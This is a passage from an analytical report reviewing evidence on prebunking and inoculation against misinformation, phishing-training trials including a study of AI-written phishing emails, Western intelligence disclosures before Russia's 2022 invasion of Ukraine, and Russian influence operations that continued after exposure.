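In their defence, van der Linden and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Simchon and co-authors, which separated discrimination from response bias across many kinds of inoculation. It found that people got better at detecting manipulation without becoming unduly sceptical of credible content. Van der Linden and Lewandowsky, who helped develop the videos, co-wrote the meta-analysis, so an independent check would be valuable. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also gives inoculation some support. People who had learned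 to judge accuracy got slightly better at identifying false statements against climate action, by 0.11, and their judgements of true statements hardly changed.

Part of the disagreement is about what inoculation should achieve. The videos teach people to spot manipulation, but a manipulative post can still be true. Pennycook and co-authors (2024) found that inoculation helped people judge whether a claim was accurate only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Van der Linden and colleagues cite this finding as evidence that the combination works, but it also shows that inoculation alone was not enough.

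An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu and colleagues, 2023), combined 42 studies with 42,530 participants. An expert statement by the American Psychological Association relied on it. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) found serious errors in the meta-analysis. At least 11 of the studies used for its result on the credibility of misinformation, carrying over a third of the statistical weight, should have been excluded, mostly because they had measured something else.

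It is also unclear how much some of these techniques persuade people. In *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* (Bruns, Gaudeul and Nohlen, 2026), 5,121 people in five European countries saw true and false climate claims, with and without seven common techniques. Overall, the techniques reduced agreement, mostly with the true claims. Name-calling reduced agreement with both true and false claims. Only appeals to authority and false dichotomies gave false claims an advantage over true ones. All seven techniques also appear in mainstream news, so someone who has learned to distrust them will distrust some honest articles too.

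### Fading, boosters and untaught techniques

Estimates of how long inoculation lasts range from two days to five months. The Twitter/X researchers cite a study in which the effects of the emotional-language video, even on recognition, faded within 48 hours. Bruns and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which inoculation weakened after about two weeks. *Bad News* has had detectable effects for up to 13 weeks, but only when players got regular reminders, called *booster shots*.

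On Instagram, the gap between viewers and the control group was still 22 points after five months. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single simple technique is easier to remember than several. This is plausible because earlier research by Maertens and co-authors found that forgetting is a leading cause of the effect's decline and that boosters aimed at memory make it last longer. But viewers and non-viewers both scored about six points higher after five months than at first. Those who answered the second time were probably more interested or better informed, so their scores are weak evidence of how much the original viewers remembered.

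An adversary can also switch to a technique that people haven't been taught. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden tested this *cross-protection* by showing *Bad News* players false headlines that used none of the game's six techniques. After the game, players rated these headlines 0.10 standard deviations less accurate, compared with 0.37 for posts that used the techniques. The reanalysis of this experiment found a small improvement in discrimination for one set of headlines (0.13) and none for the other. Some of the cross-protection may therefore have been general distrust, which lowers belief in all headlines, including honest ones.

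### Election facts with and without a warning

Inoculation combines a warning with an explanation, and most studies test the two together. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, separated them. In their first two experiments, people in the United States and Brazil read a warning about false claims of election fraud, followed by facts about how officials keep elections secure. This raised confidence in elections. In Brazil, 63.4% of those who read the material were confident in the 2022 result, compared with 56.6% of the control group.

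The third experiment, in the United States in January 2023, gave some people the warning and the facts, others the facts alone, and the rest unrelated material. The facts alone significantly improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud. With the warning added, none of the six changed significantly.

The results with and without the warning differed significantly on only one of the six measures, so they don't establish that the warning did harm. Both versions also reduced belief in the false statements, which averaged 19.5% in the control group, 12.3% with the warning and 10.6% without it. Among Republicans, the figures were 41.3%, 24.4% and 19.7%. Carey and colleagues suggest that the warning reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many of them consider biased.

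The experiment suggests that the facts accounted for most of the effect. A warning that somebody will lie about elections gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't identify the liar, so some may suspect the officials. A description of how officials check the votes gives readers something to compare a claim with.

### Phishing tests at work

Many employers send their staff harmless imitations of phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the trick. The industry calls this *embedded training*. In early laboratory studies, volunteers spent several minutes on such lessons and got better at spotting phishing. Large trials with ordinary employees have been much less encouraging.

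The hospital network UC San Diego Health ran one of the best trials of phishing training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of tests on 19,789 employees, using ten phishing emails. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Members of the control group who clicked saw only an error message. In the other four groups, those who clicked saw either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them, as a plain page or an interactive exercise.

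The click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the four training groups than in the control group. The choice of email had a much larger effect. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about the holiday policy. Even two emails about staff benefits differed by 23 points, so an adversary who finds a more convincing story can raise the click rate by more than ten times as much as the training lowered it. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

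An adversary often needs only one click to get into a network. If 20 employees get the same email and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 88%. Training that cuts each person's chance to 8.3% lowers that chance only to 82%.

The effect was small partly because few people read the training. More than half the visits to the page lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who started one and gave up. With the plain pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking. These comparisons are weak evidence, because employees chose whether to finish, and only those who kept clicking could complete several sessions. The hospital's compulsory annual security course doesn't seem to have helped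 either, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier Swiss study, found that training could even do harm. The researchers worked with a large company that sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Only half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email. The company also put a short warning, a detailed warning or no warning at the top of the emails.

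| | Clicks | Share of emails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without training | 3,087 | 5.2% |
| With training | 3,593 | 6.1% |
| No warning on the email | 3,964 | 10.1% |
| Short warning | 1,427 | 3.6% |
| Detailed warning | 1,289 | 3.3% |

In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% thought the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed they had clicked on a real attack and that the company had stopped it. Only 151 employees completed the survey, so this explanation is tentative.

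The content of the training page may also matter. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 phishing campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for the rest. Most of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, and by more when the next email used similar tricks. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails largely removed this effect. Pages that marked the warning signs in the email, the most direct way to explain a trick, slightly increased it. The university hadn't assigned the pages at random, and everyone who clicked saw one, so these estimates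 depend on statistical adjustments.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a smaller follow-up by the Swiss group, compared training with emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. According to Ho and colleagues, training reduced later clicks slightly, but no more than the warning emails did. The benefit apparently came from the reminder that phishing exists rather than the explanation of how it works.

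Some employers do report large improvements. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), the share of employees who fell for a simulated email dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, after continuous training. But the success rates of phishing emails in San Diego varied by a factor of 17 depending on the story used, so a change in the emails could easily explain a fall of this size. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks, which suggests that knowing how a company normally communicates offers some protection.

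### Phishing emails written by AI

People who learned to look for bad spelling and impersonal greetings now get phishing emails that have neither. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues used GPT-4o, an AI model from 2024, to write phishing emails for 180 American workers, based on details the workers had supplied. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace. The next level added the recipient's name and job title, the next added their responsibilities, and the most personal added a colleague and a shared project.

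Each added layer of personal detail made the emails 2.4 points more convincing on a 100-point scale and raised by 28% the odds that a worker would choose to open the link. Those odds roughly doubled from the least to the most personal email. Workers also became less likely to say they would report the email. But details that were wrong, vague or unusual for the workplace made people suspicious, so a criminal with poor information may do better with a simple message.

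In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people with moderate knowledge of phishing found AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing emails from an industry collection. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. Participants in both studies gave opinions about examples, so neither study shows how often people would click at work. The studies also don't show that publicity drove criminals to use AI, which appeals to them anyway because it produces good emails cheaply. Whatever the reason, teaching people to spot the mistakes in past phishing emails will be of little use against emails without those mistakes.

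### Why people who know a trick still fall for it

A quiz tells people that there may be a trick and gives them time to look for it, whereas at work they are trying to get through their email. Hydari and colleagues cite research in which multitasking and a heavy mental load made people much worse at detecting phishing. In Wang and colleagues' study, participants only had to scroll through a feed, but they too failed to apply a lesson they had just watched unless every post was relevant to it.

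Even an attentive person may not be able to tell a fake message from a real one. Human resources departments send real emails about holiday policy, which makes fake ones believable, just as real calls from banks help telephone fraudsters.

Confidence may make this worse, because people who think they would notice a trick have little reason to check a message that looks normal. In Francia and colleagues' survey, 93% of workers were very or somewhat confident that they could detect phishing.

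The warnings in the Swiss study avoided these problems because they appeared on the suspicious email when the employee had to decide what to do with it. They cut clicks by about two thirds, and explaining what was wrong with the email added no significant benefit. However, the company put the warnings only on its simulated phishing emails, so there were no false alarms. Real filters also flag legitimate emails, and employees who see many false alarms may start to ignore the warnings.

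A few employees who notice a phishing email can also protect the rest, because the company can block the email once they report it. The Swiss company gave its staff a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports on a simulated email arrived within five minutes. Lain and colleagues estimate that if criminals targeted 100 people in a company of 1,000, the company would get between 8 and 25 reports, probably including one in the first five minutes. During the last five months of the study, staff reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns, totalling 28,830 emails, that had got past the company's filter.

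## The American and British disclosures before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine

Between November 2021 and February 2022, the American and British governments publicly described deceptions that they believed Russia was about to stage in Ukraine, usually before anyone had seen them. Commentators call this *prebuttal*. It is similar to the warnings in the Swiss phishing study that worked when they appeared on the suspicious email itself.

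### From a private warning to public briefings

In mid-October 2021, national security officials told President Biden that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. As Calabresi recounts in *Inside the White House Program to Share America’s Secrets* (2024), Biden sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow in early November with a partly declassified version of that briefing. Burns spoke to Vladimir Putin by telephone and felt that he had made no progress. The Americans then briefed their allies, and the French and Germans replied that Russia had too much to lose. Biden told his officials to start sharing more.

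| Date | Who released it | What they said | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 December 2021 | American officials, through the *Washington Post* | Russia was planning an offensive for early 2022 with about 175,000 troops | Russia invaded on 24 February |
| 14 January 2022 | The White House and the Pentagon | Russian operatives were in place to attack Russia's own proxies in eastern Ukraine, as an excuse to invade | Apparently staged attacks in the region from 18 February |
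| 22 January | The British Foreign Office | Russia wanted to install a friendly leader in Kyiv | Russian troops failed to take Kyiv |
| 3 February | The State Department and the Pentagon | Russia might film a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses and actors | A staged bombing with real corpses on 22 February |
| 17 February | Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, at the United Nations | Russia would manufacture a pretext, hold theatrical emergency meetings and then attack | All three within a week |

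In January, the White House said Russia had operatives trained in urban warfare and explosives who might carry out sabotage several weeks before an invasion (The Moscow Times, 2022). Russia denied it. The British press release, the FCDO's *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022), named a former Ukrainian MP, Yevhen Murayev, as a possible leader and also identified four other former politicians with links to Russian intelligence.

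The February film was to show mourners, ruined buildings and military equipment, some of it made to look Western. But in the *State Department Press Briefing* (2022), spokesman Ned Price called the film one of several options and said he didn't know whether Russia would use it.

### An old method and a new plan

Officials supported their claims partly by pointing to Russia's record. On 14 January, the Pentagon press secretary, John Kirby, said he had seen this "playbook" before, particularly in 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea. If no crisis suited the Russians, he said, they would make one up. Boot's *Why the U.S. Ramped Up Its Information War With Russia* gives older examples. In 1939 the Soviet Union shelled its own troops near the Finnish border and then invaded Finland. In 1968 KGB agents in Czechoslovakia claimed to have found a cache of American arms, which helped justify sending in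 the Red Army.

This history made a plot plausible but couldn't show that one was under way, so officials relied on secret intelligence for that. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes how, in 2014, senior intelligence officials stopped the Obama administration from revealing what it knew about the Russian soldiers without insignia in Ukraine. Brookings' *Preempting Putin* adds that some Western journalists reported "both sides" of events that year and so spread the confusion Russia wanted. Officials concluded that next time they should speak before Russia did.

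The staged attack is therefore a very old method, and books and newspapers had described it for decades without deterring Russia from using it. In 2022 the two governments mostly published a *plan* to use the method at a certain place and time. Publicising a method after its use helps people recognise it again, and they can check the description against a known case. Revealing a plan may disrupt an operation before it does any harm, but the adversary also learns that somebody has been listening, and the public can't check the claim unless the adversary goes ahead.

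Russia could also easily change its plan by filming something else, whereas the Allies in Crawford's example can't switch to another beach once the Germans learn where they will land.

The description of the film was specific enough for Russia to avoid matching it. Blinken's list of possible pretexts at the UN two weeks later was much broader. *U.S. Bares Intel on Russia in Risky Strategy to Prevent Ukraine Invasion* (Lanteaume, 2022) reports that it included a bombing inside Russia, an invented mass grave, a staged drone strike and a chemical attack, real or fake. Almost any pretext would have resembled something on the list, so it was a good warning but weak evidence that the Americans knew what Russia would do. Some of it was already happening, since Putin had alleged a genocide in eastern Ukraine two days earlier.

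### Stopping or delaying the invasion

Price said that revealing the film was meant to deter Russia from making it and, if Russia made it anyway, to show that it was fabricated. Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, was more ambitious, and told Parliament in January that the disclosures would help to achieve "credible deterrence". They did not deter Russia from invading.

The disclosures may initially have had some chance of dissuading Putin from invading. According to current and former intelligence officials who spoke to The Intercept (2022), he made his final decision only just before the attack, and the CIA was still reporting in January that he hadn't decided. But Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, thinks it would have been naive to expect selective disclosures to dissuade him. Burns had told Putin privately in November what the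 Americans knew, so the later announcements could embarrass him but can't have told him much more about what they knew of his intentions.

Kirby told Calabresi that the disclosures "bought at least a week", and Blinken made a similar claim, quoted in a commentary published by Tufts University. These claims are hard to check. Biden had told allies that the attack might come on 16 February, eight days before it did, but that forecast may have been wrong. Officials had also expected Putin to wait until the Beijing Winter Olympics ended on 20 February, and Dylan and Maguire mention a Western intelligence report that China had asked him to do so.

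Douglas London, a former CIA official, warned that every disclosure left Putin fewer ways to back down without losing face. This seems doubtful, because Russia had denied all along that it meant to invade, so Putin could have sent his troops home and said that the Americans had been hysterical.

### What happened to the pretexts

By 18 February no film of the kind Price described had appeared, and Lanteaume reports that American officials could take this as a sign that exposure was working. Huminski also thinks the warnings may have stopped some planned provocations. The evidence for this is weak. If Russia was considering several options, it may have dropped the film for some other reason, or may never have got beyond discussing it.

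Russia's side did stage incidents. On 18 February an explosion shook Donetsk, in the separatist region, and local leaders called on Moscow to intervene. Calabresi treats this as the plot going ahead despite the exposure. The same day, a separatist militia posted a video of Polish-speaking saboteurs supposedly trying to blow up chlorine tanks. Bellingcat's *Documenting and Debunking Dubious Footage from Ukraine’s Frontlines* (2022) explains how investigators identified the video as fake. The file's metadata showed that it was filmed days earlier, and the explosions on the soundtrack seemed to come from a YouTube video of a Finnish military exercise. In another video, a man had supposedly just lost a leg to Ukrainian shelling, but the footage of the attack showed his artificial leg, which a later version blurred.

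The incident closest to the American warning came on 22 February, 19 days after Price's briefing. Separatist officials said that a roadside bomb had killed three people on the highway between Donetsk and Horlivka, and reporters filmed burnt bodies in a car. An explosives expert and a forensic pathologist examined the pictures for Bellingcat's *‘Exploiting Cadavers’ and ‘Faked IEDs’* (2022). They found that the marks on the car looked like bullet holes and that one skull had a clean autopsy cut made before the fire. The filmed scene was much like what the Americans had described, except that it had no obvious actors or Western weapons.

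These fakes persuaded few people in the West. The disclosures may deserve some of the credit, because journalists were expecting something of the sort. But spotting the artificial leg didn't require secret intelligence, so a competent fake would have been a better test of the disclosures. In *Why Bellingcat hopes focus on accountability can help mitigate horrors of war* (2022), Bellingcat's Nick Waters offers a different explanation, that online investigators were ready for the fakes. Dylan and Maguire think the earlier warnings may have made such people more alert, but that the investigators needed little help from governments once they started checking.

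Russia may not have needed to convince the West. The state news agencies TASS and RIA Novosti reported the chlorine video apparently without checking it, and Russian investigators opened a criminal case that cited the supposed shelling injury. Serhiy Kvit, a former Ukrainian education minister quoted in The Moscow Times (2022), thought that most of the fakes were for Russian audiences at home and abroad. Huminski points out that crediting the disclosures with removing Russia's pretext assumes that Russia needed one and that the West was its main audience. When Putin announced the invasion, he relied on general claims about genocide and NATO, so his argument did not depend on any single staged incident.

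The evidence best fits the view that Russia made low-effort fakes, largely for Russian speakers, and went ahead with the invasion whether or not foreigners believed them. Exposure may still have led Russia to abandon a more elaborate film, but only Russian documents or witnesses could show whether it did.

### Persuading allies and the public

Huminski judges the effort to convince allies "decidedly successful". Germany is the best example. In December its new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February he was warning of serious consequences and had called the genocide claim ridiculous. Dylan and Maguire attribute some of the change to publicity. A government can ignore what an ally tells it in private, but legislators and journalists ask about claims once they are in the newspapers. Even so, Scholz wouldn't publicly threaten to cancel the Nord Stream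 2 gas pipeline from Russia until Russia recognised the breakaway regions.

Others stayed unconvinced almost to the end. French intelligence thought an invasion would be far too damaging for Russia, and the head of French military intelligence later lost his job over the mistake. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Ukraine when the invasion began. In January, Ukraine's President Zelensky asked Biden to calm the messaging because it was causing panic in the markets. Ukrainian commanders mostly expected an attack in the east, even though British officials had published a map showing Kyiv as a possible target.

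The invasion would have convinced all of these governments anyway. But the disclosures probably made the Western response faster, because officials who took the warnings seriously could prepare sanctions and send weapons before the fighting started. It's hard to say how much time this saved.

There is less evidence of how the disclosures affected public opinion. Burns later said that they had denied Putin his "false narratives", and Calabresi writes that the staged incidents gave Russia no diplomatic cover. Both are judgements about how governments and the press reacted. An experiment like those on inoculation would have needed a control group that hadn't heard the warnings, which were widely reported by February 2022. The invasion came days after Russia had denied planning one, and probably did more to discredit Russian statements than any briefing.

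The effort was much less successful outside the West. Huminski says that audiences in China, India and much of the Global South cared little whether Bellingcat had confirmed a Western claim, and that some people dismiss Bellingcat as an arm of the CIA.

### The missing evidence and the plot that doesn't happen

At the briefing on 3 February, Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked Price for the declassified evidence. Price replied he had just delivered it. Lee said he had heard only allegations, and he remembered the weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. In 2003 Colin Powell, then secretary of state, had presented intelligence on those weapons to the United Nations, and it turned out to be wrong. Russian officials brought up Iraq often during the crisis.

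The British claim about Murayev met similar doubts. The BBC's *Russia-Ukraine tensions* called the press release "remarkably short on detail". *The information war over Ukraine* (Allsop, 2022) noted that it came late on a Saturday night, while Johnson's government faced a scandal over parties held during the pandemic. But Ukraine's ambassador in London found the plot believable and said that Russia had tried this before. Russia never took Kyiv, so nobody found out whom it would have put in charge.

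Price also told Lee that if Russia didn't go ahead, this wouldn't prove that it had never planned to. Lee answered that the claim was then unprovable. Both had a point. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 70% chance that an alleged plot is real (the figures here are invented), and that a proportion *c* of real plots go ahead even after exposure. If nothing happens, the chance that the plot was real becomes

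0.7(1 − *c*) / [0.7(1 − *c*) + 0.3].

If 90% of exposed plots go ahead anyway and this one doesn't appear, the listener's belief that it was real should fall to 19%. If only 30% go ahead, it should fall to 62%. So Price was right that a plot's failure to appear is weak evidence against him, provided that exposure usually stops plots. But the more often exposure stops them, the less the public can learn from what happens next, because an official who invents plots will have much the same record as one who prevents them.

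In 1961, British officials believed that Iraq was about to attack Kuwait and sent troops to defend it, but the attack never came. Dylan and Maguire call this a self-negating prophecy. American officials accepted the risk of being proved wrong in 2022. One told Lanteaume that this would be the best possible outcome because it would save thousands of lives.

People can partly avoid this problem by judging officials on claims about things that exposure is unlikely to change. Commercial satellites photographed the Russian troops and field hospitals near the border, so anyone could check the claims about the build-up. Those claims were correct, and so was the prediction of an invasion. This restored some of the trust that Britain and America had lost over Iraq, although it doesn't confirm every plot the two governments described.

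That trust could be lost again. White House officials told Calabresi they released only intelligence in which the agencies had high confidence. But after the invasion another American official said the intelligence didn't have to be solid, because it was more important to get ahead of Putin. If some releases are only guesses, people who can't see the evidence can't tell which ones.

### The risk to sources

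Publishing an adversary's secret can show them where it leaked. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, had decoded Soviet telegrams read out in Parliament to justify a police raid on the Soviet trade mission. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades British codebreakers read far less of its most secret diplomatic traffic. Dylan and Maguire report that recruits to the service used to hear this story as a warning about politicians.

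An adversary that expects publication can also exploit it. Burton Gerber, who once ran the CIA's Moscow station, thought that Putin might be planting threats for the Americans to find. Announcing a plot that Russia had made up would have damaged the Americans' credibility. John McLaughlin, a former acting director of the CIA, said that another country had responded to earlier American disclosures by feeding American agencies false material.

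The White House tried to limit the danger by asking the agencies to clear single facts or maps instead of whole reports. It also combined secrets with news reports and commercial satellite pictures, which made it harder to tell what had come from a spy. But officials who reveal less about a source give someone like Lee, or a sceptical French general, less reason to believe them. Axelrod's rule about when to use a secret favours taking the risk here, because few events have higher stakes than the largest war in Europe since 1945. The same rule is a reason not to use good sources for weekly announcements, and some American intelligence officers wanted to limit such disclosures to Ukraine.

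### Later disclosures

The White House went on to use this kind of disclosure much more widely. By early 2024, officials were finding something they wanted to publish about once a week. In August 2022, before Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Kirby listed the ways in which China might respond, including missile launches. China did fire missiles. The warning was meant to make the response less shocking, so it could achieve its purpose even if China didn't change its plans.

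In September 2023, after armed Serbs had killed a policeman in Kosovo, Kirby revealed that Serbia was moving tanks and artillery to the border. Serbian troops began to withdraw within days. But European governments had also put pressure on Serbia, and Britain had announced that it would send more soldiers to Kosovo, so it isn't clear how much the disclosure contributed.

Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, credited disclosures with deterring some of Russia's arms deals with China and Iran. Yet months of disclosures failed to stop North Korea from arming Russia, and Iran kept supporting the Houthis, the Yemeni group that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. Most of these releases exposed movements of troops or weapons rather than attempts at deception. Tanks can still cross a border after newspapers publish pictures of them, but a staged attack only works if someone believes it.

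## Exposed Russian influence operations that carried on

The 2022 disclosures mostly concerned plans. More often, researchers and technology companies expose *influence operations* that are already running. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort by a state or its contractors to shape opinion, often abroad. The investigators publish lists of fake websites and accounts, explain how the operators work, and sometimes name them. The table covers three Russian operations that continued after they were exposed in this way.

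| Operation | First known activity | Exposed | Known output | Latest reported activity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secondary Infektion | Early 2014 | May 2019 | Over 2,500 posts in six years | Early 2020 |
| Doppelganger | February 2022 | August 2022 | 7,983 campaigns on two servers, May 2023 to July 2024 | 2026 |
| Operation Overload | August 2023 | By June 2024 | Nearly 600 fakes, September 2024 to mid-2025 | November 2026 |

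The output figures measure different things, so they don't show which operation was the largest. The last two figures also cover only the period after exposure, or most of it, so they are hard to compare with earlier output.

### Secondary Infektion after 2019

The people behind Secondary Infektion posted false stories on more than 300 platforms and forums, in seven languages, often with a forged letter or screenshot as proof. They mainly wanted to set Russia's perceived enemies against each other. Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, found more than 250 suspected forgeries. From late 2016, the operators typically created an account, posted one story and abandoned the account within an hour. This made them hard to trace, but it also meant that no account gained followers, and almost none of the stories got a measurable response.

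In May 2019, soon after the operation's output had peaked, Facebook exposed a small group of its accounts. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, followed these leads to other platforms and described the wider operation in June. The operators then posted much less, but they were still active in early 2020, when they claimed that the United States had made the coronavirus in a secret laboratory in Kazakhstan.

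Exposure probably caused some of this fall, but its effect is easy to overestimate. Investigators find new posts partly by looking for habits they already know, so if the operators changed their habits after May 2019, the count will miss some of their later output. An operation exposed at its peak is also likely to shrink anyway.

The operation's only real success came after its exposure. Shortly before Britain's general election in December 2019, the operators leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States, and the documents became part of the mainstream debate. They were apparently genuine, so knowing that the operation forged documents was little help to voters.

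Graphika also cites a December 2019 Atlantic Council report on a Latvian operation that used similar tactics. One operation may have copied the other, or the same people may have run both.

### Doppelganger's disposable websites

Doppelganger's operators copied the design of news sites, including *Le Monde*, *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*, and put the copies at similar web addresses with unusual endings such as .ltd. In articles on the copies, they attacked the Ukrainian government and argued that sanctions on Russia hurt only ordinary people in the West. German journalists reported on the operation in August 2022. A month later EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation, named it Doppelganger.

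EU DisinfoLab's *Doppelganger Hub* (2022, since updated) lists what defenders did next. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in September 2022 that the operators had spent about $105,000 on advertisements on its platforms. In December it attributed the operation to two Russian companies, Struktura and the Social Design Agency (SDA). Newspapers and the French foreign ministry recovered several of the copied addresses through arbitration. The European Union sanctioned the companies in July 2023, the United States in March 2024 and Britain that October.

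The operators found ways round most of this. They bought advertisements through Facebook pages that they used once and abandoned. Meta blocked the addresses of known copies, so the operators sent readers through chains of other addresses first. By August 2024 Meta had published more than 6,000 technical identifiers linked to the operation, and 96% were addresses that only passed readers on to another site. In *Counter-FIMI*, a review for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, Colley (2026) mentions forensic research that found many of the copied sites to be basic and unfinished. Their makers may have put little work into them because they expected to lose them.

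Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), of EU DisinfoLab, reviewed the first two years of countermeasures. They concluded that the countermeasures had slowed the operation without shutting it down, and that the workarounds had produced even more web addresses and advertisements. The rising number of addresses may be a sign that blocking works, because an operator who keeps losing addresses needs more of them to reach the same number of people.

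Few people seem to have read the articles. Bavarian intelligence obtained data from two of the operation's servers, which recorded 828,842 clicks from May 2023 to July 2024, or about 104 per campaign. The average was 111 in both Germany and France and 176 in the United States. The data leave out the first 15 months and probably some later campaigns, so they can't show whether exposure reduced readership. Clicks also don't show whether readers believed the articles.

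The SDA's own files contain much larger numbers. According to CEPA, an American think tank, the agency produced 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. This was more than a year after journalists first exposed Doppelganger. The figure comes from a contractor that had an incentive to overstate its output, and it doesn't show how many people read the comments.

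Doppelganger has continued for more than four years. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes infrastructure that ran continuously from 2022 into 2026, and Lyndell (2026), in *Putin's "Doppelgängers"*, was still investigating the team behind it in October. Poor enforcement is part of the reason. Colley cites a 2026 finding by EU DisinfoLab that the SDA could still use hosting in the Netherlands, advertising services in Ireland and other businesses in Estonia and Germany, despite the sanctions. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, found that X had acted inconsistently on reports about the campaign's accounts. Doppelganger's survival shows that exposure was not enough to stop it, but we can't tell from this how it would have fared if everyone had acted on what investigators published.

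Sanctions did more immediate damage to RT, the Russian state broadcaster. After the EU banned it in March 2022, its visits from search engines fell by 100% and from social media by 70%, though its worldwide traffic fell by only 18%. RT later recovered some access through mirror sites. Unlike a fake copy of *Le Monde*, RT had regular readers to lose, who looked for it by name.

### Operation Overload and the fact-checkers

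The operators of Overload, also known as Matryoshka and Storm-1679, make fake videos and images with the logos of real news organisations. They then write to journalists and fact-checkers, asking them to verify the material. EU DisinfoLab lists Overload alongside Doppelganger but says the connection between them remains unresolved.

In its June 2024 report *Operation Overload*, CheckFirst, a Finnish company that studies such campaigns, counted more than 800 organisations that had received these requests, in over 200 emails and nearly 2,400 posts on Twitter/X. The operators first spread each fake through their own websites and accounts to make it look popular. CheckFirst found more than 250 articles that debunked or mentioned the fakes, roughly one for every ten messages. It considered this a success for the operators, since each article took up a fact-checker's time and could bring the claim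 to new readers.

By around early 2025, fact-checkers in South-East Europe reported that Operation Overload had much less effect on them. In SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, Jordi Ilić of the Croatian site Faktograf recalled that the first few emails looked like real inquiries, but then suspicious attachments and links to Telegram groups began to arrive. Vesna Radojević of the Serbian site Raskrikavanje noticed that the emails were always in English, with words like "scandal" and "shock" and a long list of links. The fact-checkers warned each other, gave examples to CheckFirst, and learned to ignore the messages.

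This is a much better result than in most of the phishing trials, probably partly because fact-checkers get many similar messages from the same source, can compare them with colleagues, and lose very little by ignoring one more request. But the evidence is what a few newsrooms said about themselves, with no count of hours saved or fakes ignored. The newsrooms also learned a good deal from private warnings, so the result can't all be due to publicity.

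The operators kept going. CheckFirst's third report, in 2025, counted more than 700 emails since the previous September and nearly 600 separate fakes, many made or altered with AI. The fakes used the names of more than 180 people and institutions. The operators had also started posting on Bluesky and TikTok.

*Operation Overload’s underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), by the London research group ISD, compared the operation's posts in the first two quarters of that year. The share of posts on X that impersonated news organisations rose from 50% to 70%, and the share in English rose from 69% to 96%. X removed 73% of the posts ISD sampled in the second quarter, up from 20% in the first, while TikTok and Bluesky each removed over 90%. ISD thought that platforms might be looking harder for the posts, or that the posts had become so predictable that automatic filters caught them.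 The posts that remained attracted little real interest, averaging less than one like each on Bluesky.

By June 2026 fact-checkers had learned to ignore emails from strangers, so the operators began impersonating people the fact-checkers trusted. BUTAC's *Strategie filorusse* (2026) describes how the Italian fact-checking site received a request for help that appeared to come from Lars Wienand, a well-known fact-checker at the German news site T-Online. Other requests appeared to come from Antibot4Navalny, the anonymous group that had helped to expose the operation. BUTAC noticed that "Wienand" was writing from a Gmail address made up of random letters and numbers, and Antibot4Navalny warned others publicly.

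The operators also kept targeting the public. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Meyer, 2026) describes a campaign against German state elections from June 2026. In September, a fake video with the *Mother Jones* logo accused the Democratic Party of paying the head of CNN to promote gender transition among children. According to Mother Jones (2026), an account with no followers posted the video and it got 155,000 views in a day, though researchers think such figures are probably inflated. In November, the operators used a real incident near Kyiv to spread claims about secret Ukrainian prisons.

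### Press coverage as proof of success

A government that pays contractors for propaganda abroad can't easily tell whether the propaganda has changed anyone's mind, but it can see newspaper articles about the operation. Contractors therefore have a reason to collect press coverage and present it as evidence of influence, even if the articles describe the operation as a fraud.

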